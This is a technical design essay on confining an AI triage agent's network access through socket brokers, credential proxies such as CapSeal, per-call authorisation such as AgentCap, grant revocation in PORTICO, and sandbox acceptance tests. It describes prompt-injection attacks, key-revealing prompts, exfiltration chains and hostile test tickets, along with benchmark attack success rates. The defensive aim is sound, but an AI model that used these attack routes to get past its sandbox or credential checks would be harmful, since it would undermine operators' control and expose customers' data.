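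AgenticOS would replace the socket with operations such as `FetchJSON`, `UploadArtifact` and `SendMessage`. Before the agent starts, a manifest lists what it needs. Each network permission specifies a domain, a path prefix, an HTTP method, a data type and a budget. If the manifest declares no network use, the agent's program contains no network functions. When the agent calls an operation, one trusted component checks it against the manifest, and a gateway then carries it out over the real protocol and adds the credentials. The agent and the gateway exchange only structured messages, and the gateway checks every field.

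This restricts the agent more than a passed socket does, but Zhao and colleagues concede that permitted operations can still combine into an attack. An agent could fetch a confidential record, have a model summarise it, write the summary to a document and upload the document, and the manifest would allow every step. They propose labelling data with its source and blocking data with certain labels at the output, or asking a person to approve. They also acknowledge that each operation has more overhead than an ordinary system call and that existing software would not run unmodified. Their paper describes an architecture but reports no prototype or measurements, so nobody can yet say how serious these drawbacks are.

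capOS, the research operating system with no ambient authority, makes a similar choice for remote login. In capOS's design, an SSH gateway keeps the network connection and gives the shell a `TerminalSession`, an interface for terminal input and output. The shell never receives the TCP socket or the SSH keys. The gateway's policy allows one interactive session with a terminal. It refuses port forwarding, agent forwarding (which lets the remote side use the client's SSH keys), file transfer, single-command requests and additional channels. The designers treat each of these as a separate power that would need its own capability, rules and audit records.

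Only parts of this exist. An earlier version of capOS ran a Telnet gateway in QEMU, a machine emulator. Calling a method on the connected socket consumed the socket and returned a terminal session, so the raw stream was no longer available. A test script logged in from outside, ran commands and confirmed that the shell held no network capability. According to capOS's *Runtime, Networking, And Shell Backlog*, the developers retired this demonstration on 10 June 2026 when they removed TCP from the kernel, and the method now returns an error. The SSH policy exists as a table of decisions that passes a test in QEMU, but no gateway calls it yet, and encrypted SSH connections are still only planned.

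capOS's shared schema also differs from the draft network interface that gave `TcpSocket` a `connect` method. In the schema, a `TcpSocket` can send, receive and close, but not connect. A `UdpSocket` still takes an address with every message, so passing one would give the recipient target selection, as it does on Linux.

Hosted agents in capOS are still a proposal, and no phase of it is finished. Each worker would get only the capabilities needed for its current task. It would have no network access unless somebody granted it, and a grant could limit web requests to particular sites, methods and headers. The system would count network requests and outgoing bytes against a budget that the worker could not raise. The model would run in a separate service without user secrets or a terminal, and a trusted runner would check each action it proposed. The first planned demonstration uses a deterministic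 stand-in for a language model, so it would not test how a real model behaves under these limits.

Sockets are simple and fast, and client libraries can keep working if they accept an open socket. A relay that only copies bytes needs no SQL or HTTP parser, so it avoids parser bugs that could let an intruder into a program with more authority than the sidecar. If the broker can hand over the TCP connection itself, no relay is needed to copy the data.

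The better choice depends on the peer. A byte stream adds little risk if the server can limit the agent to a few harmless operations, but a server can't do that for an administrator's SSH login. AgenticOS's complete ban makes sense for an operating system that must host unreviewed agents, but it is more than a company needs for one daemon with three known peers.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent

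Many peers authenticate a client by a secret in its requests, so anyone who copies the secret can use it from anywhere. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) keeps such secrets in a local broker that performs requests on the agent's behalf. The agent asks the broker for permission for one kind of action. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only on that agent's connection, for a limited time and number of calls.

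Jin and colleagues avoid a general web proxy, because one that adds the key to any request would still let the agent decide where the key goes. When the agent uses a CapSeal handle for an HTTP request, the broker checks the method, host and path, then the size and headers. It refuses any authorization header the agent supplies, which would also defeat the trick with the attacker's API key. The broker also compares the body with a fixed schema, and uses the real key only if every check passes.

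For SSH, the broker runs the command itself. Jin and colleagues reject agent forwarding, the usual alternative, because the AI agent could get signatures for unintended logins. A CapSeal permission fixes the remote host and user, the beginning of the command, the number of arguments and the size of the output. The broker also checks the server's key. The paper's sample request gives only the key type, `ssh-ed25519`, so anyone copying it would need to add the key itself.

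The experiments compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. Scripts ran three scenarios for each protocol: a legitimate request, a prompt to reveal the secret, and a prompt to use it on the wrong host or for a forbidden command or path. In the HTTP tests, both direct systems revealed the key every time and CapSeal never did. In the SSH tests, no system revealed it. All three completed every legitimate request.

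The tests don't show whether CapSeal stops misuse of a credential, because no misuse succeeded against either CapSeal or the direct systems. The 95% confidence interval for each result runs from 0 to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials. A useful test would need attacks that succeed against the direct systems.

CapSeal added little delay. The median HTTP request took 0.309 milliseconds through CapSeal and 0.160 directly, and the median SSH command took 7.678 milliseconds through CapSeal and 7.470 directly. Each median comes from 500 trials against local servers, and the SSH tests used a connection that was already open. A call to a language model usually takes seconds, so this delay would not matter to the triage daemon.

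Tightbeam, an open-source program, does the same job, but only for model services. An agent in a container sends its messages over a Unix domain socket to a program on the host. That program adds the API key, forwards the request and streams the reply back. The host selects the provider and model and keeps a log that the agent can't change. One connection lasts a whole session, so a broker could open it and pass it to the sidecar. The project publishes no measurements or attack tests.

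Both designs stop an intruder from stealing the key, but the intruder can still use it through the trusted program while they control the agent. With Tightbeam, they could send the provider any text they liked and run up charges. The trusted program therefore has to restrict requests as well as hide the key.

### Authorising each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, wraps the agent's tools and submits every call to a policy engine that contains no model. If the engine approves the call, it issues a signed token for that action and resource, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In their banking example, the token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance.

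The most useful check concerns where an argument came from. The policy marks the user's task as trusted and text from documents or tool results as untrusted. It also lists the arguments that matter, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the user also named that recipient. The engine therefore doesn't have to judge whether text looks like an attack.

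AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or suspicious call. Three such calls in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. By default, the agent loses its write permissions after the second call and all permissions after the third.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054). In the table, utility is the share of the user's original tasks that the agent completed.

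| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with it | Utility under attack without it | Utility under attack with it | Utility lost when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% | 11.7 points |
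| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The reductions are large, and the drop in completed tasks varies a good deal. On AgentDojo, AgentCap also kept more utility than Progent, a system in which the model writes the policy at run time. With GPT-4o and no attack, AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks and Progent completed 68.04%, because Progent's policies often blocked legitimate arguments that the model had not predicted. Approving and verifying a call each took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

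Results are likely to be worse in practice. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from the tools and the benchmark's descriptions of the user tasks, although they finalized them before testing. A company's daemon will meet tasks that its policy's author did not foresee. The attacks also came from the benchmarks, and an attacker who knew the policy could look for gaps in it. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used such gaps, either by changing an argument that the policy didn't protect or by arriving through a field that it hadn't marked as untrusted. Others only needed the agent to say something false, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

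In a smaller test, tokens had only a lifetime and a maximum number of calls, and eight calls got through before the limit stopped further calls. With the full policy, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls in the scenario, and the legitimate work finished.

AgentCap assumes that an attacker cannot bypass the wrapper. An intruder running code inside an ordinary agent process could bypass it by connecting directly to the tool's server. The broker design can make the assumption true if the policy engine and gateway run outside the sidecar and the sidecar is connected only to them.

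### The ticket database and the model gateway

The database and the gateway need different treatment partly because they authenticate clients differently. A PostgreSQL client logs in once, at the start of a connection, so a trusted program can log in with the password and then relay the sidecar's queries over that session. A typical model service expects a key with every request, so a trusted program has to add the key each time.

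The company first creates a database account that can do only what triage requires. In PostgreSQL, the main part might look like this:

```
CREATE ROLE triage LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON open_incidents TO triage;
GRANT INSERT (ticket, body) ON draft_assessments TO triage;
```

`open_incidents` is a view that shows only open tickets and leaves out columns such as customers' phone numbers. The administrator also has to remove `dblink` or revoke the right to use it, because PostgreSQL normally lets every account call any installed function. The trusted program should log in directly as `triage`. If it logged in as an administrator and then switched to the limited role, an intruder could send `RESET ROLE` to restore the administrator's rights.

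With this account, an intruder gains fairly little even from a raw database connection, but they could still read every open ticket, when the daemon needs only the one that set off the alarm. The two typed operations suggested earlier, `read_ticket` and `add_assessment`, can prevent this by checking arguments as AgentCap does. Monitoring passes the alarm's ticket number to the trusted program, which accepts only that number and allows one assessment per alarm, of at most 2,000 characters. This is worth the extra code because the tickets contain customers' data and the people who write them may be hostile.

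The trusted program saves the assessment as a plain-text draft that only staff can see, and an operator decides whether to publish it. If text in a customer's ticket causes the model to include last night's logs, an operator sees them instead of the customer. Because the draft is plain text, the operator's browser also loads no images from the attacker's server.

The model gateway can keep its byte stream because it can reject all but a narrow set of requests. These rules would be enough for the triage daemon.

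| Part of the request | Gateway's rule |
|---|---|
| Method and path | One fixed method and one fixed path |
| Model and provider | From the gateway's configuration |
| API key | The gateway adds its own, and refuses a request that contains one |
| Content | Text, plus definitions of the daemon's own tools |
| Files, URLs to download, web search | Refuse |
| Volume | 50,000 bytes per alarm, with a daily maximum |

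A web address in a ticket's text can stay, because no program fetches it. The gateway should build a new request from the permitted fields instead of deleting the forbidden ones, since a provider may add a feature that isn't yet on the forbidden list.

An intruder could still use the gateway to ask the model unrelated questions, within the volume limit. They could also write a false assessment of the one ticket they can see, and the database would accept it because the daemon has to be able to write assessments. The operator has to catch a false assessment by comparing the draft with the monitoring data, preferably on a screen that the sidecar can't write to.

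## Renewing, revoking and recording connections

A daemon that runs for months will lose connections, for example when the database restarts for an update, a switch fails, or a firewall drops a connection that has been idle all night. An ordinary client would call `connect` again, but the sidecar can't, so the broker has to supply a new connection.

The broker first has to detect the loss. If the database shuts down normally, the broker's next read returns end of stream. If the database machine loses power, no packet arrives and a read can wait indefinitely. The broker should turn on TCP keepalive, which makes the kernel probe an idle connection and report an error if nothing answers. Linux waits two hours before the first probe by default, so the builder should shorten the delay to about a minute.

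When the broker relays the data, the sidecar's local socket still works after the database connection fails, but the broker should close it. If the broker instead joined the old socket to a new database session, the sidecar's client library could send the second half of a transaction to a session that never received the first half. A trusted program that offers typed operations can reconnect without involving the sidecar, because it can detect where each operation begins and ends.

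### Three ways to replace a connection

In the first arrangement, the broker automatically replaces a lost connection and sends the new socket over the control channel. An intruder can make the broker reconnect by deliberately breaking a connection, but can't influence where the new connection goes.

In the second approach, the sidecar asks for a connection by a fixed name, such as `tickets`. If there is only one database and one gateway, the names lead only to peers the sidecar is already connected to, but if there are twelve regional databases, it can choose among all twelve. Like an allowlist, asking by name also lets an intruder decide when and how often to connect. The broker can prevent this by allowing one live connection per name and refusing names that an administrator has closed.

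The third option is to restart the sidecar, which then inherits new connections. This doesn't let the sidecar choose its targets either, and it removes any code that an intruder has loaded into memory, though it doesn't undo changes the sidecar saved to files. But if the database fails every few minutes, the restarts would keep triage from finishing anything unless the daemon saves its progress.

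For the triage daemon, the best default is for the broker to replace connections without being asked, with a restart if several replacements fail in a row. Letting the daemon request connections by name is more useful when it has many possible peers but rarely needs them, because the broker would otherwise have to keep a connection open to each one.

### Taking a connection back

The sidecar keeps its access to a passed socket after the broker closes its own copy. According to Linux man-pages' *close(2)*, the kernel frees its record of an open file or socket only when the last descriptor for it closes. Dumazet also described `close` as removing one reference from a count, and gave descriptor passing as an example, on a Linux mailing list.

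Asking the sidecar to close its own copy is not reliable either. An intruder who controls the sidecar can ignore the request. Even in an uncompromised sidecar, if one thread is waiting in a read when another closes the descriptor, Linux keeps the connection open until the read finishes, and the read may still succeed.

`shutdown` revokes a connection by acting on the connection itself. Linux man-pages' *shutdown(2)* (2025) specifies that the option SHUT_RDWR disallows all further sending and receiving, but does not mention copies of the file descriptor. The Perl documentation's *shutdown* entry, which covers Perl's version of the call, describes it as a more insistent form of `close` because it also disables forked copies in other processes. A copy passed to another process should behave the same way, because it also refers to the shared socket.

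A shutdown can't take back data that the sidecar has already written. On Linux, as the GNU C Library's *Closing a Socket* explains, the kernel still delivers that data to a TCP peer and then signals the end of the stream. The kernel discards anything that arrives from the peer, and reads return zero. The seccomp filter is still needed after a shutdown to stop the sidecar from reconnecting the socket.

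To use `shutdown`, the broker has to keep a copy of each TCP socket it passes. According to Linux man-pages' *pidfd_getfd(2)*, `pidfd_getfd` can copy a descriptor from another process without its cooperation, but the separate user accounts that protect the broker's descriptors from the sidecar normally also prevent the broker from copying the sidecar's. Granting the broker the privilege to trace other users' processes would be worse than keeping a spare descriptor.

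An administrator can also destroy a socket from outside the process that holds it. The help text for the kernel option, *INET*, describes an operation that lets a privileged process close other processes' sockets and interrupts any calls waiting on them. The `ss` command offers this as `--kill` and lists the sockets it closed. According to Ubuntu Manpages, it silently skips sockets that the kernel can't close, so an empty list may mean that the connection is still open. This can easily happen on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and 9, where the option was turned off according to a Red Hat Bugzilla report still under discussion in 2023.

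| Method | What it requires | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Broker closes its copy | Nothing | The sidecar's copy keeps working |
| Broker calls `shutdown` | A copy kept since the handover | Every copy stops, but data already written still goes out |
| Administrator destroys the socket | High privilege and a kernel option | Every copy stops, if the kernel supports it |
| Relay ends both of its connections | A relay in the data path | The sidecar is cut off, and the relay can discard data it has not forwarded |
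| Peer ends the session | Control over the peer | The session ends, but the broker may open another |

The relay gives the cleanest result because the sidecar never had the peer's socket. The broker should still call `shutdown` on its end of the local pair before closing it, in case one of its child processes has inherited a copy.

Ending the session at the peer is useful when the broker has failed or an administrator no longer trusts it. It can also stop work the client has already started, whereas PostgreSQL may keep running a long query for some time after its client disappears. However, a broker that automatically replaces lost connections will reconnect, so the administrator should disable the `triage` account before ending its session. Similarly, the broker should mark a name as revoked before it shuts the connection down.

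### Rights that outlast the step that needed them

Revocation requires deciding when a connection should end if nobody has noticed an attack. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, which often get access to a file or tool for a whole task when they need it for only one step. The access remains after that step, and the agent can still misuse it because of an injected instruction or its own mistake.

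His system, PORTICO, is a trusted program between the model and its tools. Each task has a written contract that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what ends each temporary grant, and what PORTICO must always refuse. In his main example, an agent adds a timeout setting that affects two source files. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, and the process then works as follows:

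1. The agent asks for the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing it. A handle is an opaque reference tied to one task, one resource, one kind of action and one period of validity, which he calls an epoch.
2. The agent reads and edits the file through those handles. PORTICO checks the handle at each call.
3. The tests pass. PORTICO started the tests itself, so it trusts the result and ends the grant.
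4. PORTICO removes the handles from the options shown to the model. If the agent tries an old one anyway, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The model can't end or extend a grant by reporting that a step is complete, and it can't reopen a closed one by requesting it again. That requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of the next workflow phase.

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of ending grants by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them.

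| Attempt after the grant should have ended | Succeeded with PORTICO | Succeeded without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing through an old handle, in a fixed sequence of calls | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| File, git and network actions by a scripted agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same kinds of action by a live model told to reuse the handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

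The live model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, and both systems allowed all the legitimate uses before the grant ended. The clean split in the results confirms that the mechanism works, but it is little evidence of how often agents misuse old access, because each test made the agent try. Santos-Grueiro presents the smaller tests as targeted checks rather than estimates of how often attacks succeed.

The effect of withdrawing access on task completion is less clear. In 185 runs of coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 and a fixed allowlist completed 180. Some of PORTICO's failures came from grants that were too narrow or requests the contract couldn't express, so withdrawal can't explain the whole difference. In a closer comparison on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model setup, while a version that kept access for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro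 attributes the gap to contracts that ended access too early, contracts with no trusted way to restore it, and models that didn't ask again. In a separate run of 14 contracts on real projects, both versions completed all 14, so the effect seems to depend heavily on how well the contract is written.

He also tested whether hiding unavailable options makes a model attempt fewer forbidden actions. In one set of runs, PORTICO blocked fewer attempts when the options were hidden than when the model saw a broader menu (67 against 84), but in another set it blocked more (48 against 39). So there is no good reason to expect the triage model to attempt fewer forbidden actions just because the broker hides closed connections from it.

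The principle of tying access to a trusted event applies well to sockets, but PORTICO's method of withdrawing access applies only in part. PORTICO can cancel a handle by changing its own records because every action goes through PORTICO. The sidecar's writes to a passed TCP socket go through the kernel but not the broker, so the broker has to shut the socket down to withdraw access. A relay is closer to PORTICO because all the data passes through the relay.

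Timing is also harder with sockets. PORTICO handled one request at a time in the experiments, and Santos-Grueiro warns that a system with simultaneous requests must check the handle again immediately before each action. Data in a socket's send buffer has already passed that check. His threat model also excludes an intruder who bypasses PORTICO or takes over its runtime. The network tests used stand-in hosts, and he lists databases among the tools he has not tested. The triage builder can reuse the lifecycle but can't assume the experimental results will carry over.

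### Fifteen-minute connections

Suppose the broker gives each of the triage daemon's three connections a lifetime of 15 minutes. Each connection is then replaced 96 times a day, so the broker makes 3 × 96 = 288 handovers a day. If connecting, authenticating and passing a socket takes a tenth of a second, the handovers take 28.8 seconds a day, nearly all of it in the background.

The broker should open the new connection before it ends the old one, so that a long model reply doesn't stop halfway. It might give the old connection two minutes to finish and then shut it down. A connection can then last up to 17 minutes, and the daemon may briefly have six open.

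The broker can't open the operator's connection, so the operator's client has to reconnect and log in again. A client certificate can automate this, but an operator who has to type a code would do so 32 times in an eight-hour shift. It would be more sensible to require one login per shift and set a shorter limit for idle connections.

Short lifetimes limit some kinds of exposure. If a child process accidentally inherits a connection, that connection stops working within 17 minutes, provided the broker shuts it down rather than only closing its own copy. If an administrator replaces the database's certificate or removes its address from the configuration, the change takes effect at the next handover.

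They do little against an intruder in the sidecar, who receives each new connection as the old one ends and so has access to the database 24 hours a day. To reduce that access, the broker has to leave periods with no connection. Borrowing the idea of trusted events from PORTICO, the broker could open the database connection when monitoring raises an alarm, and end it when the daemon has saved its assessment or after 15 minutes, whichever comes first.

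With 200 alarms a day and 30 seconds of database access for each, the connection would be open for 100 minutes a day. This takes 200 database handovers a day instead of 96, but it removes 1,340 minutes of access, about 93%. An intruder can still wait for the next alarm or try to cause one, but this is a much better use of extra handovers than renewing an idle connection all night.

Volume limits have to apply per alarm or per day, not per connection. If the relay's 50,000-byte allowance reset with every new socket, an intruder could get a new allowance just by dropping the connection.

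### What to record

PORTICO records each action it permits or refuses, and each grant and withdrawal, along with the task, target, handle and reason. The broker can keep a similar record of connections somewhere the sidecar can't write.

| Event | What the broker records |
|---|---|
| Handover | Time, a unique connection number, the name and address of the peer, the certificate or operator it authenticated, the version of the configuration, the sidecar's process ID and start time, the reason, and the expiry time |
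| Refusal | Time, the name that the sidecar requested, and the reason |
| Renewal | The old and new connection numbers, whether a timer or a failure caused the renewal, and how long the two overlapped |
| Closure | Time, which side or person ended the connection, the reason, and the bytes sent in each direction |

The process's start time helps distinguish processes that had the same ID, since Linux reuses process IDs and a daemon may restart many times in a year. With 288 handovers and 288 closures a day, at 500 bytes per entry, the record grows by 288,000 bytes a day, or about 105 MB a year, so there is no need to delete entries early to save space.

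A broker that passes a TCP socket and closes its own copy can record the handover, but it cannot reliably detect when the connection ended or measure how much data it carried. A report from the sidecar would be unreliable after a break-in. This is another reason for the broker to keep a copy or use a relay.

Even a complete record shows only who was connected, when, and how much data passed, so a false assessment produces the same entry as a true one of the same length. A sudden 300 MB transfer would stand out, but a stolen 400-byte key would not. The record also leaves out connections made by the peer, so it would not show that a query had made the database connect to the payroll server. To investigate such cases, the company needs the logs of the database and the gateway, or those of a program that authorises each call. Those logs may contain customers' data, so they need stricter access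 controls and probably a shorter retention period than the connection record.

### Leaks, limits and overload

When connections are renewed often, failing to close old sockets soon causes an outage. Suppose the sidecar never closes them, has 20 other descriptors open, and has a limit of 1,024, a common default on Linux. At 288 new descriptors a day, it reaches the limit in about three and a half days. After that, the kernel closes each new descriptor on arrival, so the sidecar gets no more connections. Shutting down the old sockets does not help, because each one stays in the descriptor table until the process closes it. The builder should monitor the number of open descriptors and restart the sidecar if it keeps rising.

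If the broker also fails to shut down old connections, the database is affected first. PostgreSQL accepts 100 connections by default, so a daemon that leaks 96 a day would use nearly all of them within a day and could lock staff out of the ticket system. Limiting the `triage` account to three or four connections confines the damage to the daemon.

Descriptors can also build up between the two processes. If the sidecar hangs, the broker's replacement descriptors stay in flight (sent but not yet received), and their connections remain open. According to Arch Linux's manual, sending fails with ETOOMANYREFS if the sender has more descriptors in flight than its limit on open files, unless it has a particular privilege. Kernels before 4.5 generally had no such check. The broker should wait for the sidecar to acknowledge each socket before sending another under the same name, and shut the connection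 down if no acknowledgement arrives.

A new connection also starts without the old one's state. In PostgreSQL, this state includes open transactions, temporary tables, prepared statements and session settings, so the client library has to set them up again. Recovery is harder if the connection fails after the sidecar sends an assessment but before it receives a reply. The database may or may not have saved the text, and sending it again could create a duplicate. If each assessment carries the alarm's number and the database accepts only one assessment per alarm, the sidecar can safely repeat the request.

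A sidecar that can ask for connections can overwhelm the broker. An intruder or a badly written retry loop that sent ten requests a second would make 864,000 a day, 3,000 times the planned number. The broker should accept only one pending request per name, wait longer after each failure and set a daily maximum. If the company runs many sidecars, the broker should also add a random delay so that they don't all reconnect at once after a database outage. Revocation commands need a separate channel with its own capacity, because an administrator is most likely to need them while the broker is busy.

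If the broker crashes, relayed connections close but passed TCP connections stay open, and the broker loses the copies it kept for revoking them. The service manager should therefore stop the sidecar whenever the broker stops, and restart it only after the broker has recovered.

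## Testing that the isolation holds

Reading the configuration file isn't enough to confirm that the isolation works, because a misspelled setting, an older kernel or a launcher that skips a step can leave the sidecar with powers the design was meant to remove. Whoever decides whether to accept the triage daemon should therefore test a staging copy with invented tickets. The tester also needs two canaries, which here are servers that accept and log every connection.

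The procedure below is a worked example, since nobody seems to have published acceptance tests for this design.

### Inspecting the running sidecar

The tester first checks the process from outside. Linux reports a process's seccomp state in a line of `/proc/PID/status`, where PID is the process's number. Cook (2012), in */proc/pid/status*, explained that he added this line to the kernel because a process that checks its own state may be killed, and an unusual filter can make that check falsely show no filter.

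The sidecar's `/proc/PID/status` should have `Seccomp: 2` (a filter is active), `NoNewPrivs: 1`, and only zeros after `CapEff` (the root privileges in force). For comparison, the sample file in Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_status(5)* is from an unconfined process and has `Seccomp: 0`, `Seccomp_filters: 0` and `NoNewPrivs: 0`. Each thread has its own status file under `/proc/PID/task`, and the tester should check them all. Recording the number of filters also helps, because a lower number after an update means a filter is missing.

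The tester next checks the sidecar's open descriptors, listed in `/proc/PID/fd`. During a test alarm, the sidecar should hold its control channel, its log output, three local stream sockets and a few descriptors that its language runtime created. The tester should reject the deployment if the list includes an io_uring queue or a socket that nobody can explain. The list identifies sockets only by number, so the tester has to look them up by running `ss` in the broker's network namespace. The passed sockets belong to that namespace, and `ss` would omit them if run in the sidecar's. The control channel should have no path or name, and its other end should belong to the broker.

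Inspection can't show that the controls work. A filter can be active and still allow `connect`.

### A fixed program in the sidecar's place

The tester now replaces the sidecar's program with a small test program and starts it with the same launcher, user and restrictions. The test program, which contains no model, tries each forbidden call and prints the result.

FreeBSD's Capsicum tests are a good model. They open two sockets, enter capability mode, and then call `bind` on the datagram socket and `connect` on the stream socket. Both calls must fail with ECAPMODE, an error that only capability mode produces. Permitted calls such as `recvmsg` may fail because the test gives them invalid arguments, but they must not fail with ECAPMODE.

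The exact error matters on Linux too. If the filter were missing, `connect` would still fail because the empty namespace has no route, so a test that accepted any failure would pass. EPERM, the error filters usually return, is also ambiguous because the kernel returns it even without a filter when an ordinary user tries to mount a disk. systemd lets the builder choose the filter's error, so a test build can use a rare one such as EUCLEAN. If several filters refuse a call with an error, the program receives the error from the most recently installed one, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF*. Every filter in the test build should therefore use the same error.

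Because the filter returns a distinctive error, EUCLEAN, the program can check the whole list of permitted calls. It tries every system call number from 0 to 600 that isn't on the list, each in its own child process. It expects EUCLEAN for each call unless the filter has a separate rule for it, as with `clone3`. The program can pass zeros as arguments because the filter runs before the kernel examines them.

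A call the filter refuses never reaches the other controls, so a run with everything switched on tests only the filter. The tester should repeat the connection tests in staging with one control enabled at a time. A new TCP socket should fail to connect with ENETUNREACH when only the empty namespace is in place, and with EACCES when only Landlock is.

The triage broker passes only local sockets, but a later version might pass TCP ones, so a test broker should pass a TCP socket connected to one canary. The program then tries to dissolve the connection, connect the socket to the other canary, and listen on it. The filter should block all three. With Landlock alone, the program should be able to dissolve the connection but not make a new one, and `listen` will probably succeed. The test would show whether it does on the company's own kernel.

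FreeBSD's tests also start a thread before entering capability mode and check that the thread loses access too. The Linux program should repeat its attempts from a second thread and a child process. It also needs a 32-bit build, because system call numbers differ between calling conventions. According to the kernel documentation, the biggest pitfall is filtering by system call number without checking the architecture.

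All of these tests would also pass on a machine with its network cable unplugged. As the documentation of a WebAssembly package on Hex, the Erlang package registry, puts it, "A sandbox that silently refuses everything looks exactly like one that works." The test program must therefore exchange a message with each of the three permitted peers, and an unconfined copy on the same machine must reach both canaries. If either check fails, the refusals are not evidence that the isolation works, and the tester has to repair the network and start again.

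### capOS's refusal tests

capOS can run WebAssembly programs, and its developers test what happens when such a program has no grant for files or sockets. According to capOS, the test dates from 13 May 2026. It boots the system in an emulator and runs a program that makes the blocked calls directly. It covered five calls at first and nine by the end of that day, six for files and three for sending, receiving and shutting down on sockets. Each had to return error 52, which means "not implemented".

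When the developers later implemented the file calls, the correct result for a program with no directory became error 8 (invalid descriptor). They updated the expected result one call at a time instead of accepting any error, so the test can still catch an unplanned change.

The three socket calls still return 52 because they are not implemented. This is weak evidence of isolation, since the test never reaches a permission check. WASI's socket proposal specifies a different error, EACCES, when a policy denies access. capOS also has no matching test in which a WebAssembly program with a socket grant sends data, because it has not yet connected these calls to a network stack.

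Its test of random numbers is more convincing because it runs both with and without access to a source of randomness. With access, the program must read 64 bytes, and without it, the same call must return the code 52. The file tests also cover both allowed and forbidden access. A program writes a file in its own directory and reads it back, but absolute paths and paths containing `..` must fail.

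A builder can copy this method, but the results don't show whether a Linux sidecar would stay isolated. The tests don't include a language model, a passed Linux socket or an attacker trying to bypass the isolation.

### Testing the broker

To test the broker, the fixed program sends it bad requests from the sidecar's end of the control channel. It asks for an unknown name, a host and port instead of a name, a name containing a zero byte, a name a megabyte long, and a name an administrator has revoked. It also sends a hundred requests at once and tries to pass the broker a descriptor. The broker should refuse each bad request without connecting anywhere, and keep serving good ones.

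capOS treats environment settings for WebAssembly programs this way. Its tests supply too many entries, an entry that is too long, too much text in total, and an entry with a zero byte in the middle. In each case capOS must stop before the program starts. Shortening the input would be worse, because a shortened name might match a different peer.

The tester also has to test with the wrong peers. The tester can make the database's name resolve first to 169.254.169.254, which is outside the permitted range, and then to a canary inside the range that has the wrong certificate. The broker must not pass a socket in either case. On the operator's port, the tester connects once with an expired certificate and once without ever logging in.

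The next test runs the real sidecar's receiving code against a deliberately faulty broker. The broker makes four mistakes: it sends two descriptors in one message, a datagram socket, a listening socket, and the gateway's socket under the label `tickets`. The sidecar can't detect the last mistake when connections are relayed, so the real broker's test must check that each label leads to the right peer.

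Finally, the tester searches all the logs for the passwords and keys used in the tests. capOS does this for its SSH gateway, where one test checks that the secret behind the development key never appears in the output.

### The acceptance table

In this table, "filter error" means EUCLEAN in the test build and EPERM in production. The tester should repeat the tests in the table once with the production settings.

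| Stage | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Status of every thread | Filter active, no root privileges, sidecar's own user |
| Inspection | Descriptors during an alarm | Control channel, logs, three local stream sockets, known runtime descriptors |
| Inspection | Interfaces and routes | Loopback only, switched off, and no routes |
| Positive | Exchange a message with each peer | All three succeed |
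| Positive | Unconfined copy connects to both canaries | Both log a connection |
| Fixed program | Create TCP, UDP, raw, vsock and Unix sockets | Filter error |
| Fixed program | `connect`, `bind`, `listen` and `accept` on each passed socket | Filter error |
| Fixed program | `sendto` with an explicit address | Filter error |
| Fixed program | `io_uring_setup`, `pidfd_getfd`, `ptrace`, `unshare` | Filter error |
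| Fixed program | `clone3` | The error for a call that doesn't exist |
| Fixed program | Any call from a 32-bit copy | Kernel ends the process |
| One control at a time | Connect a new TCP socket to a canary | ENETUNREACH from the namespace, EACCES from Landlock |
| Broker | Request `tickets` during an alarm | One socket, connected to the ticket database's relay |
| Broker | Unknown, revoked, oversized or malformed name | Error, and no connection |
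| Broker | Descriptor sent to the broker | The send fails |
| Broker | Address out of range, or wrong certificate | Error, and no socket |
| Faulty broker | Two descriptors, or a socket of the wrong type | Sidecar closes them all and reports an error |
| Failure | Stop the broker | Service manager stops the sidecar |
| Real agent | Ordinary ticket | Staff see a draft assessment |
| Real agent | Hostile tickets | No canary logs a connection, and no planted secret leaves the staff's view |

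One wrong result should be enough to reject the deployment. The tester also can't accept the deployment if a positive test fails, no matter how many refusals the other tests produced.

### Hostile runs with the real agent

The last stage uses the real agent and model. The tester writes tickets that ask for last night's logs at a canary's address, for an SQL query that connects to a canary, or for an image link containing a customer's details. The test data includes an invented secret so that leaks are easy to search for. A run counts as a breach if a canary logs a connection, a forbidden call succeeds, or the secret reaches someone who should not see it. Checking where the secret ends up tests the limits on the peers, because the kernel allows those bytes through.

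The tester should also count blocked connection attempts. If the agent never tried to connect in 300 runs, the runs tested the model's behaviour and not the kernel's controls.

Fixed tests matter more than an agent's failure to break out, because a model may ignore the hostile instruction or write an exploit that doesn't run, and a newer model may succeed where it failed. The fixed test program makes every forbidden call on its list each time it runs, and if a call succeeds, the tester can tell which control is missing. Runs with the real agent are still useful because they can reveal a route missing from the list. The tester can also replace the model gateway with a scripted server that returns the most harmful actions the agent's code accepts. The code then carries them out without anyone having to persuade a model first.

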